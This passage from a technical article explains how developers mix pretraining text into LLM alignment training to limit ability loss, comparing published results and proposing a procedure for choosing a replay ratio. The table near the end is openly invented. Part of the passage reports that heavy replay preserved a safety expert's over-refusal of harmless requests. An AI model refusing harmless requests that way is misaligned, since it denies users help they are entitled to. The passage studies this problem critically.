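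The gap can be larger in alignment training, where developers often exclude the user's messages from the loss, as Alibaba did in its supervised stage. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 tokens, 100 come from web pages and 900 from conversations. If users wrote 60% of the conversation tokens, only the other 360 count toward the loss. The web text makes up 10% of the batch but about 22% of the tokens that train the model. Two developers who both report 10% replay could therefore be training on quite different proportions of it.

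### Anthropic's models without a pretraining loss

Some models may not need replay during RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters without adding a pretraining loss. RLHF imposed a severe alignment tax on small models, but at 13 and 52 billion parameters it improved average zero-shot scores and left few-shot scores about the same.

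The choice of tests may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results. Anthropic's average covered knowledge, common sense and word prediction, but not the reading comprehension and translation tests on which OpenAI's models lost the most. Both companies used HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. On the zero-shot version, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model fell from 78.1% to 74.3% without replay and rose to 80.7% with it. Anthropic's larger models improved on HellaSwag without replay, so the choice of tests cannot explain the whole difference.

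Anthropic's models had also trained on pretraining text shortly before RLHF, in a stage called context distillation. Anthropic gave a pretrained 52-billion-parameter model a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, followed by other text, and recorded its predictions for that text. Half of the text came from pretraining data and half from StackExchange questions and answers. Anthropic then trained models of every size to match the recorded predictions without the prompt, using a KL divergence loss over 350 million tokens. Its result supports leaving pretraining text out of RLHF, but does not show how the models would have done without this earlier stage.

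Model size is another likely explanation, because larger models tend to forget less. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. A developer who tunes the replay weight on a small model, as OpenAI did, could therefore choose more replay than a large model needs.

Anthropic's results on code also differ from Alibaba's. Anthropic fine-tuned some models on Python, then trained them with ordinary RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models' programming scores rose, presumably because they became better at following instructions. RLHF may still have damaged their programming knowledge, since better instruction-following could have outweighed the loss.

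Later research helps explain why RLHF may need less replay than supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* attributes the lower forgetting in reinforcement learning to training on the model's own current answers, not to the KL penalty. Supervised training on answers generated once by the starting model did not prevent forgetting as well, but generating new answers every epoch (each pass through the prompts) substantially reduced it.

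*RL's Razor* also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In a small controlled experiment, forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's output probabilities, whichever method was used. Fine-tuning a model on answers from another model that had already been through reinforcement learning preserved as much earlier ability as the reinforcement learning had. A supervised stage that uses answers from people or other models may therefore need more replay than the reinforcement learning stage after it. OpenAI's models are an important exception, because they lost much of their reading comprehension during RLHF even though they trained on their own answers.

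### What newer recipes reuse

It is unclear how many developers still mix pretraining text into alignment training in 2026. The report on a recent model, *Motif 3* (2026), gives the supervised stage's batch size (33 million tokens) and its learning rate throughout, but describes the data less precisely. The data came mainly from selected datasets in Nvidia's Nemotron family, with other collected and synthetic data, and the mixture changed during the stage. The description does not mention pretraining text, but the collected data could include some.

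Motif 3's developers kept much of the pretraining setup for supervised training, including an objective that trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. They applied this objective to new data, so this is not replay.

Several other recent recipes preserve abilities by reusing earlier models as teachers. In its review of earlier work, *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) describes how GLM-5 goes through its post-training stages in sequence and then learns from the final checkpoint of each. MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra learn from several specialist models at once. For subjects without a specialist, the teacher is an earlier version of the model being trained.

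Qiu also cites an experiment in which developers fine-tuned an aligned Qwen3-8B model on internal documents. The model's instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79. Training it to match its earlier version on unrelated prompts brought the score back to 83.

An aligned teacher cannot restore abilities that alignment training has already damaged, and neither can a KL penalty toward the aligned model. To restore them, the developer needs an earlier checkpoint or suitable data.

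### How a fixed replay share affected the newest skill

Qiu's own experiment measures how increasing this kind of replay affects new learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, in that order, each from a different expert model. For each subject, the model answered some prompts, and training moved its token probabilities toward the expert's.

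From the second stage onward, some training steps replayed prompts from earlier subjects. The teacher for these steps was the student model from the end of the previous stage. Under a shared budget, each stage had seven replay steps, split among all the earlier subjects. Under a fixed share, each earlier subject got seven steps of its own, or three in a smaller version. The final stage always had 21 steps on instruction following, so replay did not displace any new training.

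| Replay | Replay share of final stage | Average of 14 tests | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 42.87 | 39.30 | 36.34 |
| Shared budget | 25% | 46.66 | 48.66 | 36.29 |
| Three steps per earlier subject | 36% | 48.12 | 51.75 | 35.76 |
| Seven steps per earlier subject | 57% | 48.95 | 53.34 | 35.10 |

Moving from the shared budget to seven steps per subject raised the overall average but caused mild dilution, lowering the score on the newest subject by 1.19 points. The student scored 22.69 on instruction following before any of the training, so even the model with the most replay kept about 91% of the improvement seen without replay. The 1.19-point loss is larger than the variation from repeating the tests, but its size could change if the training were repeated.

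The safety scores make heavy replay look better than it was, because two of the three safety tests reward only refusals. On the third, XSTest, the model without replay answered 94.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The models with a shared budget answered 71% to 83%, and those with seven steps per subject answered at most 27%. The safety expert answered 25.2%, so replay preserved the expert's over-refusal along with its refusals of harmful requests.

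When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the shared budget had a higher overall average than seven steps per subject, 48.51 against 47.53. The better replay ratio therefore depended on how the evaluation counted over-refusal. The experiment did not replay pretraining text, but a developer choosing a ratio for web text could also pick the wrong one because of how an evaluation counts over-refusal.

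### Merging optimizers as an alternative

Developers can also limit forgetting without replaying any data. Averaging a model's weights before and after RLHF is one way. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, instead combine models at every training step. In slightly simplified notation, their main method computes

θ_new = θ_old + (1 − α)F(Δθ) + αF(θ_SFT − θ_base)

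Here Δθ is the ordinary update, θ_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and θ_base is the base model. F keeps a random selection of the parameter changes and sets the rest to zero. The last term adds a small part of the change from supervised fine-tuning, scaled by α.

This term pushes the model away from the base model so, going by the formula, it should be less likely than pretraining replay to bring back toxic or unhelpful behavior. For the same reason, the method would not restore abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged.

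Lu and colleagues used DPO to train two Qwen1.5 models and Llama 3 8B with an optimizer that merges models during training. Compared with an ordinary optimizer, it raised average scores on ability tests by 0.5 to 1.3 points and scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, by 0.12 to 0.24. Merging the models only once, after DPO, lowered both Qwen models' scores on another preference test, AlpacaEval 2.0.

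Developers still have to tune the method. Average ability dropped to 7.4 at one extreme of the α values tested. Across the other settings, it peaked at 41.8 and then fell to 39.2, while the MT-Bench score kept rising to 4.85. The method also needs extra memory to store the change from supervised fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues did not test refusals or over-refusal, and Qiu's experiment shows why those tests matter for merging. Combining the experts' weights stage by stage, without training, gave a higher overall average (50.42) than any of the replay settings. But the merged model responded safely to only 19.6% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 91.1% for the model with seven replay steps per subject. Online merging is a different method and may preserve refusals better.

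### A procedure for choosing the ratio

Developers cannot safely copy a ratio from any of these recipes, but the recipes and the controlled experiments together suggest a way to find one. A developer should first run alignment training without replay, preferably on a model of the size intended for release. If that model has lost no important ability, there is little for replay to restore.

If there is an alignment tax to reduce, the developer can mix replayed pretraining text into the alignment stage, where the alignment examples continue to reinforce the new behaviour. The developer first tries several weights for the replay loss with a fixed amount of replayed text, then several amounts at the best weight. Every run should use the same number of alignment examples. The code should average the replay loss so that adding text does not also increase its weight. A rising loss on pretraining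 text during training suggests that the weight or the amount is too low.

Each model, including the base model, needs tests with harmful requests and with harmless ones that look suspicious, both as chat messages and as plain text to continue. The plain-text tests matter because replay cancelled OpenAI's reduction in toxicity when the prompt was only the start of a sentence, but not when it asked for respectful text. People should also compare answers from models trained with and without replay.

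Before seeing the results, the developer sets a safety floor, the worst safety results it will accept. In the invented example below, the attack success rate may be at most 5% in chat and 8% in plain text, and over-refusal may be at most 10% in either format. People must also prefer the replay model's answers to those of the model without replay at least 48% of the time. The base model scores 62 for ability and has an attack success rate of 60% in chat and 65% in plain text.

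| Weight | Passages per answer | Ability | Preferred to no replay | Attack success, chat | Attack success, plain text | Over-refusal, worse format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54 | – | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 8 | 57 | 50% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 59 | 50% | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| 20 | 8 | 61 | 49% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| 80 | 8 | 62 | 41% | 11% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 57 | 49% | 3% | 7% | 7% |
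| 10 | 32 | 60 | 51% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

A weight of 80 restores all the lost ability but fails on safety and human preference. A weight of 20 fails because attacks in plain text succeed 12% of the time, which is too high even though the model keeps 88% of the safety improvement that alignment training gave without replay. It would look best if the developer tested only chat. A weight of 10 meets every limit and recovers five of the eight points of lost ability.

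At that weight, using four passages per answer instead of eight lowers ability by two points, and using 32 raises it by one. If eight passages double the training time, as they did at OpenAI, and the added time grows in proportion to the text, training with 32 would take two and a half times as long as with eight, so most developers would probably choose eight.

The plain-text result for a weight of 10 is close to the limit. If the 7% came from 500 requests, a 95% confidence interval would extend above 9%, so the true rate could be too high. At the same measured rate, the developer would need about 2,500 requests for the whole interval to fall below 8%. Without that many requests, a weight of 5 is safer.

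Picking the best of several runs also favours lucky results. The developer should retrain both the chosen model and the model without replay with different random seeds, then test them on new requests. If the chosen setting no longer meets the floor, the developer can use a lower replay weight or release the model without replay and accept the alignment tax.
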